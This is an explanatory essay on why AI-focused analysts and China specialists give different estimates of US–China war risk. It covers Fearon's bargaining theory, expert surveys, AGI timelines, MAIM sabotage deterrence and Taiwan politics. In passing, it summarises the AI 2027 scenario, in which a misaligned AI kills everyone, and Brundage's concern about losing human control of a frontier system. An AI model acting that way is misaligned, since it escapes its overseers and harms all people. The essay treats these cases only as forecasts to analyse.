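# Why AI-focused analysts and China specialists give different estimates of US–China war risk

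## What a war-risk estimate measures, and who makes one

The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, both build advanced AI, and disagree over Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims and Washington arms. AI-focused analysts, who study and write about advanced AI, often expect the danger of war to grow as artificial general intelligence (AGI) comes closer, because a government that sees its rival about to gain overwhelming power may attack while it still can. China specialists, who are regional and security experts on China, Taiwan and US–China relations, usually see Taiwan as the main source of danger and AI as a minor one. Some security scholars take AGI seriously but doubt that it would cause a war.

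AGI here means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, but definitions vary. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, require human-level performance over "a broad spectrum of tasks". Aylward, Engelke and colleagues (2026), in *Welcome to 2036*, a survey for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, require it on "any task". Superintelligence means AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field. A stricter definition makes the forecast date later, even if nobody has changed their mind about the technology.

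### The people behind the estimates

Two of the best-known AI-focused writers on this subject are Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety and wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) cite both for the claim that a country that alone had powerful AI might upset nuclear deterrence and gain a decisive strategic advantage. Patell and Guest define this advantage as the "ability to secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power" and keep that position indefinitely. Such a country could impose its will on all others, including nuclear powers.

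Not all AI-focused analysts believe this will happen. Patell and Guest, who work at two AI policy institutes, think it "not at all clear" that such an advantage is possible. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, where Guest works, gives reasons for doubt, including that even a superintelligence would struggle to neutralise a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival noticed.

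Bonny Lin and Brian Hart are China specialists at the China Power Project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). *Surveying the Experts* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) reports how 79 former US officials and China experts answered 17 questions in December 2025. Most had more than 20 years in the field and knew Mandarin. The questions covered rare earths, Japan, Russia, purges in the Chinese army and the risk of war over Taiwan, but not AI. Markus Garlauskas, a former US intelligence officer who directs the Atlantic Council's Indo-Pacific Security Initiative, also worries about Taiwan. Commenting on a survey by his colleagues there, he said Chinese exercises around the island were starting to look like rehearsals for an attack.

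The third view comes from scholars of war and security. Burdette and Demelash studied the possible political consequences of continued rapid progress toward AGI, and judged the probability of preventive war "low in absolute terms". Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argue that building AGI would not by itself bring geopolitical dominance, since a state would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power, and might fail to (CNAS 2026). *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 volume edited by Mitre, Horowitz and colleagues for the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, brought together political scientists such as James Fearon and Karl Mueller and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage.

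The gap is wide, since one group's central worry does not appear in the other's questionnaire, but it is hard to quantify because many of the strongest statements are not numerical. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* finds a "significant risk" of war in the run-up to one state developing superintelligence, while Burdette and Demelash call the risk "low in absolute terms". Both phrases could describe a 4% chance of war between nuclear powers.

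### Why rational governments might fight

Most of the argument about AGI and war relies on one theory, which people on different sides share. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) starts from the puzzle that war is costly, so two governments that think clearly should be able to find a deal that leaves both better off than fighting. In Fearon's example, two parties are dividing $100. Either can go to war instead, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each of them (half of $100, less $20), so both do better with any split from $31/$69 to $69/$31. A good explanation of war has to show why the two sides fail to agree on such a split.

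Fearon found two explanations convincing. In one, each side has private information about its strength or its resolve and a reason to bluff, so talks cannot reveal what a fair deal would be. AI plausibly makes this worse. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* points out that satellites can help an outsider estimate a data centre's capacity but not work out what is running inside it.

The other explanation is the commitment problem, which arises when the balance of power is about to shift. Arguments about AGI rely mostly on this explanation. In an extended version of the $100 example, with invented figures, the two sides divide $100 every year. Each values a dollar next year at 90 cents today, so the whole stream is worth $1,000. They are evenly matched this year, but from next year on, the rising side would win a war nine times out of ten. War costs each side $200.

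If the declining side fights now, it can expect $300 (half of $1,000, less $200). If it waits, it can get at most the whole $100 this year and nothing after that, because by then its chance of winning a war will be too small to justify the cost, and the rising side can take everything. The declining side therefore fights, even though a permanent even split would have been worth $500 to each side, compared with $300 each from war. The rising side would promise that split today, but nobody can hold it to the promise once it is strong.

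Fearon's general condition for rational war, in cases where the declining state keeps some share afterwards, is δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)². Here p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning now and later, δ is the weight both states put on the next period, and c is the declining state's cost of war relative to what is at stake in one period. The condition is met when the coming decline is too large relative to the cost of fighting. In the invented example, the declining side would do better to accept its decline if war cost it more than $400.

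This is preventive war, in which a state attacks because it expects a rival to become much stronger, even though the rival is not about to attack. In pre-emptive war, a state attacks because whoever strikes first has the advantage. The forum post uses "pre-emptive" for the preventive case. Powell (2006) later argued that the same basic mechanism drives both kinds of war. Fearon adds that the declining state fears "the peace it will have to accept" after its rival has grown stronger, even if it does not fear invasion. By this logic, Chinese leaders could have a motive to attack an American AI programme without expecting an American invasion, and American leaders could have the same motive to attack a Chinese one.

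Patell and Guest build on this literature to ask how the United States could make a promise of restraint believable, and Burdette and Demelash also cite Fearon. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what to put into the theory, namely how big the shift in power would be, whether leaders would see it coming, and how much a war would cost them. Someone who expects AGI to give its owner near-certain victory sets p₂ close to 1, while someone who expects nuclear weapons to keep working as a deterrent assumes a smaller shift and a very large c.

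### Different questions produce different numbers

Estimates of war risk often answer different questions, so it helps to check what each one measures before comparing them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Preventive Priorities Survey 2026* (Stares, 2025) reports the answers of about 620 of the roughly 15,000 US officials, foreign-policy experts and academics invited to take part. The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* quotes figures from the prediction market Manifold, and its writer says they are not a China expert. The table lists these alongside the sources already introduced.

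| Source | Window | Event | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stares | 2026 | A severe crisis over Taiwan that involves the United States | "Even chance" |
| Lin and colleagues | Three years | US–China military conflict over Taiwan | 41% of respondents see a higher risk than a year earlier, 24% a lower one |
| Aylward and colleagues | Ten years | China tries to take Taiwan by force | 70% of respondents expect it |
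| Manifold, in *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* | To the end of 2027; before 2030 | Invasion of Taiwan | About 22%; about 37% |
| Burdette and Demelash | If rapid progress toward AGI continues | Preventive war over AGI | "Low in absolute terms" |
| *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* | The run-up to superintelligence | War to stop a rival getting there | "Significant risk" |

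The time window alone can produce a tenfold difference between estimates. Somebody who thinks there is a 10% chance of war over the next ten years, spread evenly, should say about 3% for three years and about 1% for one year. But a danger that depends on AGI falls mostly in the later years, so a one-year survey will miss nearly all of it. Stares acknowledges that the Council's survey leaves out broad trends, including technological developments, because experts cannot judge them over twelve months. The survey does include AI as a tool, in that one of its thirty events is an AI-enabled cyberattack on US critical infrastructure, also with an even chance.

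Estimates also differ in the event they cover. Stares gives an even chance of a severe crisis, which is far more common than a war. Manifold's figures are for an invasion, and the writer who quotes them thinks they probably leave out blockades. They don't measure the risk of a US–China war either, since the United States might stay out. Estimating that risk requires multiplying them by the chance that Washington would fight if China invaded. In Lin and colleagues' survey, 68% of respondents agreed that Beijing now sees Washington as less committed to Taiwan's defence than a year earlier.

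A small difference in wording can change which place respondents rank as riskier. Lin and colleagues asked where Chinese military escalation, intentional or accidental, was most likely in 2026, and 43% chose the South China Sea and 33% the Taiwan Strait. Stares's respondents rated an armed confrontation in the South China Sea involving the United States as unlikely, but gave the Taiwan crisis even odds. The two panels may well agree, since ships ramming each other near a reef would count under Lin and colleagues' question but not under Stares's.

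For AI, the equivalent question is whether sabotage counts. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), under which states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. An analyst who counts a cyberattack on a data centre as conflict will give a much higher figure than one who counts only open war. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high extreme of views on how likely preventive conflict is, and Burdette and colleagues at the low extreme. Some of that difference may arise because "conflict" can include sabotage that a scholar of preventive war would leave out.

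Some estimates are also conditional. Burdette and Demelash's judgement assumes continued rapid progress toward AGI. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* puts the chance that a country gains a decisive strategic advantage above 50% if that country alone develops superintelligence. Reading either as an unconditional forecast for the coming decade would be a mistake, and in the second case would probably overstate the chance by a lot.

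The share of respondents who expect an event is not an estimate of its probability. Aylward and colleagues found that 70% of their 447 respondents expect China to try to take Taiwan by force within ten years. If those 70% each put the chance at 55% and everyone else put it at 20%, the average estimate would be 44.5%. The 41% in Lin and colleagues' survey is even less like a probability, because it reflects only which way people think the risk has moved.

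*Welcome to 2036* surveyed mostly people who are not China specialists, and 58% of its respondents expect AGI by 2036, on that demanding definition. If everyone answered both questions, at least 28% must expect both AGI and an attempt to seize Taiwan. More than 40% of respondents foresee a world war in the decade, and the most common view among them, held by 43%, is that it would start over Taiwan or in the East or South China Sea. Expecting AGI soon is clearly compatible with seeing Taiwan as the most likely place for a war to start. However, respondents answered the question about how a world war would start by naming places, so a war over AI would be counted only under the place where the fighting began.

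### A worked example

Putting two estimates into the same form shows where they differ. In this example, which uses invented people and numbers, Ames is an AI-focused analyst and Cole is a China specialist. Both are asked for the chance of a US–China war in the next ten years, and both put the risk of war over Taiwan at 10%. Each then adds a second route to war, in which the country that is behind in AI attacks to stop its rival's AGI. This route has three steps: AGI arrives or is plainly close, the trailing country's leaders believe it will be decisive, and they then attack. Multiplying the probabilities of the three steps, each given the steps before it, gives the risk from this route.

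| | AGI in ten years | Leaders believe it decisive | They then attack | War over AGI | Total, with Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | 60% | 50% | 20% | 6% | 15.4% |
| Cole | 20% | 10% | 5% | 0.1% | 10.1% |
| Cole, with Ames's AGI date | 60% | 10% | 5% | 0.3% | 10.3% |
| Cole, with Ames's other two figures | 20% | 50% | 20% | 2% | 11.8% |

The totals are slightly below the plain sums because both wars could happen, and the calculation counts that case only once. For Ames, the total is 1 − (0.90 × 0.94) = 0.154.

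The third row shows that if Cole accepted Ames's AGI forecast in full, tripling the chance, the total would rise by about two-tenths of a percentage point. This suggests that China specialists would not come round to the AI-focused analysts' view just by seeing how fast the technology is moving. On the AGI route, Ames and Cole differ by a factor of 3 on the date, a factor of 5 on what leaders would believe, and a factor of 4 on what leaders would do about it. The last two, which together make a factor of 20, are questions about governments, and it is not obvious that people who study AI have better information on them.

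The arrival date of AGI matters to Ames's estimate, which would fall from 15.4% to 11.8% with Cole's 20% for AGI. The date makes much difference only to someone who already thinks the later steps are likely, which may be why AI-focused writers argue about it so much.

Estimates also depend on the condition in the question. When asked for the risk of war given that AGI arrives within the decade, Ames says 19% and Cole says about 10.5%. The gap between their estimates grows from five points to more than eight, although neither has changed their beliefs.

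Ames's 50% for what leaders believe combines several judgments. Patell and Guest list three things that a rival of the United States might doubt: that a decisive advantage is technically possible, that the United States is on track to get one, and that it would want to use it to threaten the rival's survival. If leaders had an 80% chance of accepting each one, and the three were independent, the chance of accepting all three would be 51%. Ames's figure therefore assumes a government that is easily convinced. But the belief does not have to be true. Patell and Guest stress that the risk of attack may rise if rivals merely perceive American AI as a severe enough threat, so an expert who is sure that AGI would not be decisive has not shown that the figure in the middle column is small.

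The weakest part of this arithmetic is its assumption that the risk of war over Taiwan is 10% whatever happens in AI. History gives some reason to doubt that. Fearon's own case is 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. He thinks it hard to argue that this fear produced the war by itself, but it made Berlin much more willing to run risks in a crisis that had begun over something else. Fear of a rival's progress in AI could have the same effect in a crisis over Taiwan. The island also makes many of the world's most advanced chips, so control of it would affect who leads in AI afterwards, and Fearon shows that bargains are harder to strike when the thing in dispute is a source of future power.

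Suppose the table's 10% risk of war over Taiwan doubles to 20% if leaders come to believe AGI is decisive. Ames's total then rises from 15.4% to 17.8%, and Cole's from 10.1% to 10.3%. A China specialist who classifies wars by where they start would count some of Ames's extra risk as the risk of an ordinary war over Taiwan.

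## Why AI-focused analysts expect AGI to raise the risk of war

The AI-focused case for worrying about war applies the commitment problem to AI. In this argument, AGI comes soon and speeds up AI research so much that a small lead becomes a large one. The country that is behind believes its survival is at stake and cannot rely on its rival's promises, so it attacks while an attack can still work. Few writers defend all of these steps. Several assume them for the sake of argument, to show that a policy they dislike would lead to war.

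### When AGI might arrive

Some of the best-known forecasts from 2025 put AGI, or something close to it, in 2027. Miles Brundage, writing in the volume that Mitre and colleagues edited, predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. In AI 2027, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, AI companies automate their own research in early 2027 and reach superintelligence by the end of the year. Barnett and Scher (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought that AI smarter than the smartest humans might arrive in the 2020s or 2030s, as they wrote in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*.

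Forecasts from 2026 vary even more. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI (2026) aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though a company's target is weaker evidence than a forecast from someone with no commercial interest. In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the first general AI system in October 2032. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports much later dates. If AGI arrives before 2100, its median expert expects it in 2050 and its median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) in 2047.

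The Institute's definition is demanding, since AI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In another 2026 report, it suggested, based on recent benchmark results, that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Someone who accepts the 2050 date can still accept the rest of the argument about war, but most of the risk would then fall after the ten years that Ames's estimate covers.

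### How a small lead could become a large one

A lead of a few months in a technology usually matters little, because the rival soon catches up. Such a lead in AI might matter more if AI systems take over the research that produces better AI, which is known as recursive self-improvement. In AI 2027, an AI that codes better than the best human programmers speeds up AI research by a factor of 4, a superhuman AI researcher by 25, and a superintelligent AI researcher by 250.

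If AI development speeds up enough, a country that stays three months behind the leader may end up with AI too weak to compete with the leader's. At normal speed, the gap between the two countries' systems is three months of work. At 25 times normal speed, the leader does about six years of work, measured at the normal pace, in those three months, and at 250 times it does about 62 years.

The multipliers are the scenario writers' own estimates, and they cover only research. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, who works at RAND, points out that people would still have to validate discoveries and manufacture goods. He expects many of the advantages of advanced AI to take years to become tangible, and superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields.

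The argument that AGI raises the risk of war depends on AI improving quickly, but not too quickly. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think that if AI improved gradually, other countries could roughly keep up and nobody would gain a decisive military advantage. Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy also notes that a slow transition might never put the United States far enough ahead, but adds that a very sudden one could leave China no time to react. He thinks a transition lasting months to years would probably give China time to notice and respond.

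Theft could also close the gap. In AI 2027, China steals the leading American model in early 2027, and Katzke and Futerman note that the Soviet Union obtained key information from the Manhattan Project. They think that if foreign spies can get into an American superintelligence project, rivals may keep up and the project loses much of its purpose, but if spies can't get in, a rival may see force as its only way to stop the project.

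### Why the country behind might attack

Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) made the best-known case that superintelligence would be decisive. He compared its military importance to that of nuclear weapons, wrote that those who have it "will wield complete dominance over those who don't", and argued that the free world's survival depended on winning the race to build it. Katzke and Futerman accept his premise for the sake of argument, and argue that it would give the Chinese government the same reason to stop an American superintelligence that Aschenbrenner gives Americans for building one.

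They add that American advocates have made this fear easy to justify. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2024 of a coalition of democracies using AI to gain "robust military superiority" and bring about an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the American position after the Soviet collapse. A Chinese official could conclude from this public essay that some Americans hoped to use AI for permanent dominance. But Amodei is not a government official, so his essay is poor evidence of what the US government intends.

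The fear is strongest if AI threatens nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power is safe from invasion because it can retaliate, and Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would endanger that ability. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, the whole danger depends on whether AGI undermines deterrence. The winner of the race will not "rule the world" if deterrence survives, but if it is undermined, countries will take big risks to preserve their ability to strike, whoever wins. Fearon expects deterrence to survive, though leaders might still fear that it won't.

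In AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argue that rivals would not believe a promise by the leading country not to abuse its power. They say Russia, for example, would not be reassured if the United States promised to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. This is the commitment problem from the $100 example. Delaney suggests the United States might get around it by building a rule into its AI that it must not help overthrow foreign governments and must block attempts to create a new AI without the rule. He thinks Washington might be reluctant to limit itself that much, and China would also need some way to check that the rule was there.

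The last step is an attack by the country that is behind. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines the United States on track to reach superintelligence three months before China. China may then have to decide whether to accept defeat or do something dramatic, such as striking American data centres. In the best case, he thinks, both sides see this coming and make a deal.

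A full-scale attack on the United States would invite nuclear retaliation, which would be as bad for China as losing the race. Katzke and Futerman think a rival might still gamble on a limited attack with cyber operations, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons, hoping the war would stay limited. The attack would need to destroy enough data centres or chip plants to remove the American lead before superintelligence existed.

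They consider three conditions under which the United States could race without a serious risk of war, and doubt all of them:

- Its rivals have not realised how important superintelligence is. In that case they are not racing, and the United States has no reason to race either.
- It can hide its progress. They think this unlikely, because a project of this size would leave traces in energy use, construction and supply chains.
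- China thinks it has a good chance of winning. That requires a very close race, which leaves no time to spare for safety.

The evidence that a government falling behind in AI would attack its rival is the argument's weak point. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to transformative AI, in which the players who were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. The game's designers thought a trailing state would probably feel justified in attacking unless a treaty protected its autonomy after the other side deployed such AI. But players in a game don't risk their own cities, and people who join a game about an AI race have probably already accepted that the race matters. Burdette and Demelash think an attack is unlikely.

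### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang share most of these premises but think the threat of sabotage, which MAIM relies on, could keep the peace. They see MAIM as the default situation between AI powers and want governments to make it more stable. Their *Superintelligence Strategy* combines MAIM with keeping advanced chips away from dangerous actors and staying competitive in AI.

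Delaney, drawing partly on their paper, lists the possible attacks in order of severity:

1. Cyberattacks on training runs and data centres.
2. Sabotage that nobody can trace, such as hiring American criminals to cut fibre-optic cables or damage grid connections.
3. Frequent assassinations of leading AI researchers.
4. Conventional missile strikes on data centres and the power grid.
5. Tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure.
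6. Nuclear explosions high above the United States, which would send out an electromagnetic pulse and destroy electronics across much of the country.

He thinks the likelihood drops greatly from the top of this list to the bottom.

*Superintelligence Strategy* compares mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) with nuclear deterrence. If each government knows that its rival would sabotage an attempt at AI dominance before it succeeded, neither has much reason to try. The idea fits current technology fairly well, because frontier AI training needs many thousands of advanced chips, and large data centres are hard to hide and easy to damage. Delaney adds that China could start with cyberattacks, which would show Washington how seriously it took the threat and leave time to negotiate. A China worried enough to sabotage American AI would probably also agree to limits on its own AI, which would make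 a deal easier for Washington to accept.

The main objection is that nobody knows when to strike. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but progress toward superintelligence is gradual and mostly happens inside computers. Hendrycks and Khoja focus on "intelligence recursion", their term for fully autonomous AI research, as distinct from today's AI-assisted research. Delaney thinks even that threshold would be unclear, and that the United States could approach it in steps too small to provoke an attack.

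Mazarr thinks the uncertainty would make MAIM dangerous. Each side would watch the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia", as he and two colleagues put it in an earlier essay, and might start a war because it misread what it saw. He also doubts that the threat is credible, since neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. The threat also gives each state a reason to build superintelligence quickly, because a state that had it before the attack came could prevent the attack.

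He also thinks the Cold War comparison is backwards. Nuclear deterrence worked because each side could retaliate after absorbing an attack, so neither gained by striking first, whereas MAIM works only if a first strike succeeds. He would rather have both governments promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, keep up in AI, and make their infrastructure hard to destroy.

Delaney argues that vague threats can still deter, even when thresholds are unclear. Russia does not know exactly what one of its jets would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, and it is more careful as a result. This is a good reason to think MAIM could slow an open race. It is less reassuring about false alarms, because a breakthrough inside a data centre is hard to see, unlike a Russian jet in NATO airspace.

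Barnett and Scher point out that MAIM also requires AI projects to be secure enough to keep terrorists and criminals from stealing their models, but not so secure that a rival government could no longer watch and sabotage them. Nobody has shown that such a level of security exists or that it would last.

### Crises that nobody plans

Brundage thinks a crisis could happen even if no government ever decides that AGI is decisive. His argument begins with competition between companies and does not depend on the ideas of AGI or superintelligence. He says some firms used to wait many months before releasing new models, but by 2025 outside testers typically had days or weeks to examine them. He expects governments to face the same pressure as they adopt AI for national security, because a country that is much more cautious than its rivals will think it is falling behind.

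One possible result is a flash war, in which the automated systems of two militaries react to each other so quickly that they do serious harm before any human understands what is happening. The term recalls the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading helped cause a sudden plunge in the US stock market. People who doubt that wars start by accident often point out that leaders in past crises had at least a little time to talk. Brundage thinks AI could take that time away, and in 2025 he saw no public evidence that governments had done much to prepare.

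He also worries about preventive war over a rival's AI, which he calls pre-emptive war. The United States and the Soviet Union took a long time to reach a fairly stable balance, which required new doctrines, diplomacy and contacts between their militaries. AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months. His other two possible crises are a catastrophic AI-assisted biological attack or cyberattack, and a loss of human control over a frontier system.

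He therefore concludes that an "international crisis (or worse) is likely the default outcome" of current approaches. The "default" is what happens if governments and companies continue as they were in 2025. He thinks strict safety and security standards, with a way to verify them, could prevent such a crisis. His claim covers much more than war between the United States and China, including a terrorist attack with an AI-designed pathogen. He gives no probability for a war.

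### How likely they think war is

Few of these writers give numbers. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that the race to superintelligence "will end in war, a deal, or effective surrender", but neither of the two endings of AI 2027 is a US–China war. In one, a misaligned American AI kills everyone. In the other, the United States makes a deal with China's superintelligent AI. Scott Alexander leaves readers to decide how likely a deal would be.

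Barnett and Scher use their own judgement to rate the risk of war in four possible futures. They give the ratings in words, not percentages.

| Scenario | What happens | Risk of war | Risk of losing control of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Countries build the means to stop dangerous AI development, then stop it together | Low | Low |
| Light-Touch | Companies lead and governments mostly leave them alone, much as in 2025 | Mid | High |
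| US National Project | The US government races to build advanced AI and control it worldwide | High | High |
| Threat of Sabotage | Countries slow each other's AI through threats of sabotage, as in MAIM | High | Mid |

The authors rate the risk of war lower when companies race than when the US government does, but they don't expect the race to stay private, because governments will probably step in as AI becomes strategically important. They put MAIM, whose proponents recommend it partly as a way to keep the peace, in the highest category of war risk.

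Delaney comes closest to a numerical estimate. He gives about a 70% chance that China would expect to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China does expect that, he gives about a 60% chance that it would attack in ways that delay American AI by at least six months, and if it does, about a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about 25%, his estimate of the chance that MAIM will slow AI development by six months or more.

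In Delaney's figures, China attacks effectively in 42% of cases (0.7 × 0.6) and the United States refuses to back down in 40% of those, so both happen in about 17% of cases. That is close to a chance of war, but Delaney doesn't present it as a forecast of war, and it shouldn't be read as one, because the United States could, for instance, carry on in hardened underground data centres without fighting back. The figure also assumes that the United States is heading for superintelligence ahead of everyone else, so it would need to be multiplied by the chance of that.

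Delaney estimates a 60% chance of an attack, while Ames estimates a 20% chance of war. Part of the difference is that Delaney counts any attack that causes a six-month delay, including cyberattacks and sabotage that nobody can trace.

### Whether to race at all

AI-focused analysts disagree most about what to do. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race even though both would prefer that neither did.

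Katzke and Futerman think this gets the payoffs wrong. A race could end in war, in a superintelligence that nobody controls, or in a small group seizing power at home, so they think a country does worse by racing alone than if both countries hold back. In their illustrative numbers, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country should therefore hold back if its rival does and race if its rival races, which they call a trust dilemma.

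With these numbers, holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, where p is the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is better whenever p is above one in nine. If restraint by both sides were worth 3 instead of 10, p would have to be above one in two. A government that sees the race as a disaster for everyone therefore needs very little trust in its rival to justify holding back, but one that sees it as only somewhat worse than a deal needs a lot.

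Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the winner of a race to AGI could dominate everyone else. In 2025 they did not think the major powers were in such a race yet, and they worry that acting as if they were would help start one. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist in the volume that Mitre and colleagues edited, instead thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which governments can't tell how close their rivals are to AGI, so a faster and more open race could be safer.

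Barnett and Scher want governments to build the means to halt frontier AI worldwide and then use them. A halt would remove the fear of a rival's breakthrough, but somebody would have to enforce it. In a 2023 *TIME* article quoted in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that the countries in such an agreement should be willing to destroy "a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Brundage wants common standards without a halt, but he also includes the threat of military action among the ways to enforce them, after measures such as cutting off chips. He distinguishes this from a pre-emptive strike because it would punish a breach of well-defined rules. A nuclear power that had never accepted the rules might not see the difference, so Barnett and Scher's low estimate of the risk of war under a halt depends on the main AI powers joining it.

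Some AI-focused writers expect AI to make a war over Taiwan worse without starting it. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* suggests that American or Chinese leaders might not grasp the importance of AGI until they are already fighting over the island, and might then attack the other side's chip plants and data centres. Delaney thinks Chinese attacks on AI infrastructure in the United States would seem less outlandish once a war over Taiwan had begun.

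## Why China specialists look first to Taiwan

China specialists start from an existing dispute. Chinese leaders have never renounced force against Taiwan, and the United States leaves open whether it would fight for the island. War could break out without any new technology if Beijing decided to use force and Washington decided to resist. Specialists therefore study what could make those decisions more likely, including politics in Beijing and Taipei, the American commitment to Taiwan, the condition of China's armed forces (the People's Liberation Army, or PLA), and the daily encounters between ships and aircraft around the island.

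### The Party's claim

Unification matters to the Chinese Communist Party partly because the Party has staked its authority on it. The Pentagon's annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025*, cites Chinese officials who call unification "a natural requirement" for national rejuvenation, the Party's programme for restoring China to greatness. The report describes a Party that is very sensitive to complaints at home that it fails to defend Chinese interests, and that sees Taiwan's political leaders as a threat to its legitimacy.

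The Party's concern for its legitimacy raises the risk of war, because no Chinese leader can easily let Taiwan go. If a government in Taipei declared formal independence, Xi Jinping might feel he had to act even if China would suffer greatly. But the same concern lowers the risk, because losing a war over Taiwan would probably hurt the Party more than waiting would. Adam Savit directs the China Policy Initiative at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump. He told Kapper (2026), in *Will China Really Invade Taiwan in the Next 5 Years?*, that the political risks of an invasion for the regime are "incredibly high". Someone who accepts both points will expect China to pressure Taiwan for decades while keeping force in reserve.

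Xi's speech of 12 November 2026 fits that expectation. He called unification an "unwavering historical mission" and said it would certainly happen, but urged peaceful means and did not mention force, according to *China's Xi says Taiwan 'reunification' must happen as history cannot be stopped* (2026). Officials in Taipei rejected his offer of autonomy under "one country, two systems". Their spokesman, Liang Wen-chieh, said the wording on unification was much the same as before.

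Su Chi, a former secretary-general of Taiwan's National Security Council, is more worried. In VOA's *Taiwan’s local elections set stage for 2028 presidential race* (2026), he warns that Xi's recent statements suggest unification now matters more to Beijing than rejuvenation as a whole. A leader with that priority might accept a war that ruins China, which would make little sense for one who wants Taiwan as part of a strong and rich China. The evidence is a handful of speeches, which two experienced observers in Taipei read differently.

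### Taiwan's elections

Chinese military pressure has followed Taiwanese politics closely. Lai Ching-te of the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which Beijing accuses of seeking independence, became president in May 2024. The PLA held large exercises around the island after his inaugural address and after his National Day speech that October. CSIS's *Tracking China’s Increased Military Activities in the Indo-Pacific in 2025* traces the record activity of 2025 back to the month he took office.

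Lai's next test is the 2028 presidential election, and his party, the DPP, did well in the local elections of 28 November 2026. Huizhong Wu (2026) reported in *Taiwan's opposition keeps control of Taipei in local elections* that the DPP claimed ten of the island's 22 cities and counties, although it could still lose one in a recount. It held five before. The political scientist Chen Shihmin told Wu that the result would unite the party behind Lai in 2028.

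A second term for Lai is far from certain, though. He won in 2024 with 40% of the vote because two opposition candidates, from the Kuomintang (KMT) and the smaller Taiwan People's Party, split the other 60%. In November, according to VOA, his party, the DPP, took 48% of the vote for mayors and county heads, and the two opposition parties together took 47%. If those parties agree on one candidate, the race could be close.

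Another DPP victory would raise the specialists' estimate, because Chinese leaders could conclude that waiting was not making unification more likely. A KMT victory would lower the estimate for some years, since the party favours closer ties with China and would give Xi a reason to wait. But a KMT victory would not settle the dispute, because no major party in Taiwan supports "one country, two systems".

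### The American commitment

Chinese leaders also have to judge whether the United States would fight. Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, at the White House in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November, and officials expected a fourth meeting in Florida in December. In May, Xi warned Trump that mistakes over Taiwan could bring the two countries into conflict, according to UA.News' *Trump has yet to approve $14 billion Taiwan arms sale*. In Shenzhen, Xi told him to do the "right thing" on Taiwan to avoid major setbacks in relations, according to the Chinese state news agency, cited in The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026).

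The same agency reported that Trump told Xi the United States does not support Taiwan independence. This is the usual American wording. Beijing wants Washington to say that it "opposes" independence, and Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* notes that Trump did not go that far, even in the Chinese account. The White House had not yet published its own account. Although the difference is one verb, Taiwan's foreign ministry had already protested in September when Chinese officials pressed for the stronger word, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Says US Does Not Support Taiwan Independence*.

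Arms sales are a more concrete sign of commitment. In December 2025 Trump approved $11 billion of arms for Taiwan, the largest sale ever. A second package, worth about $14 billion, has stalled. It includes Patriot missiles, an air defence radar and an automated command system. After the May summit Trump called the package a good "bargaining chip" that he was holding in "abeyance", according to Channel NewsAsia's *Taiwan sees continued US arms sale support after midterm election*, and Taiwanese officials think it may slip to 2027. Analysts quoted in Focus Taiwan's *U.S. may delay Taiwan arms sale amid more Trump-Xi meetings* (2026) thought Washington might delay the sale because Trump and Xi had more meetings ahead.

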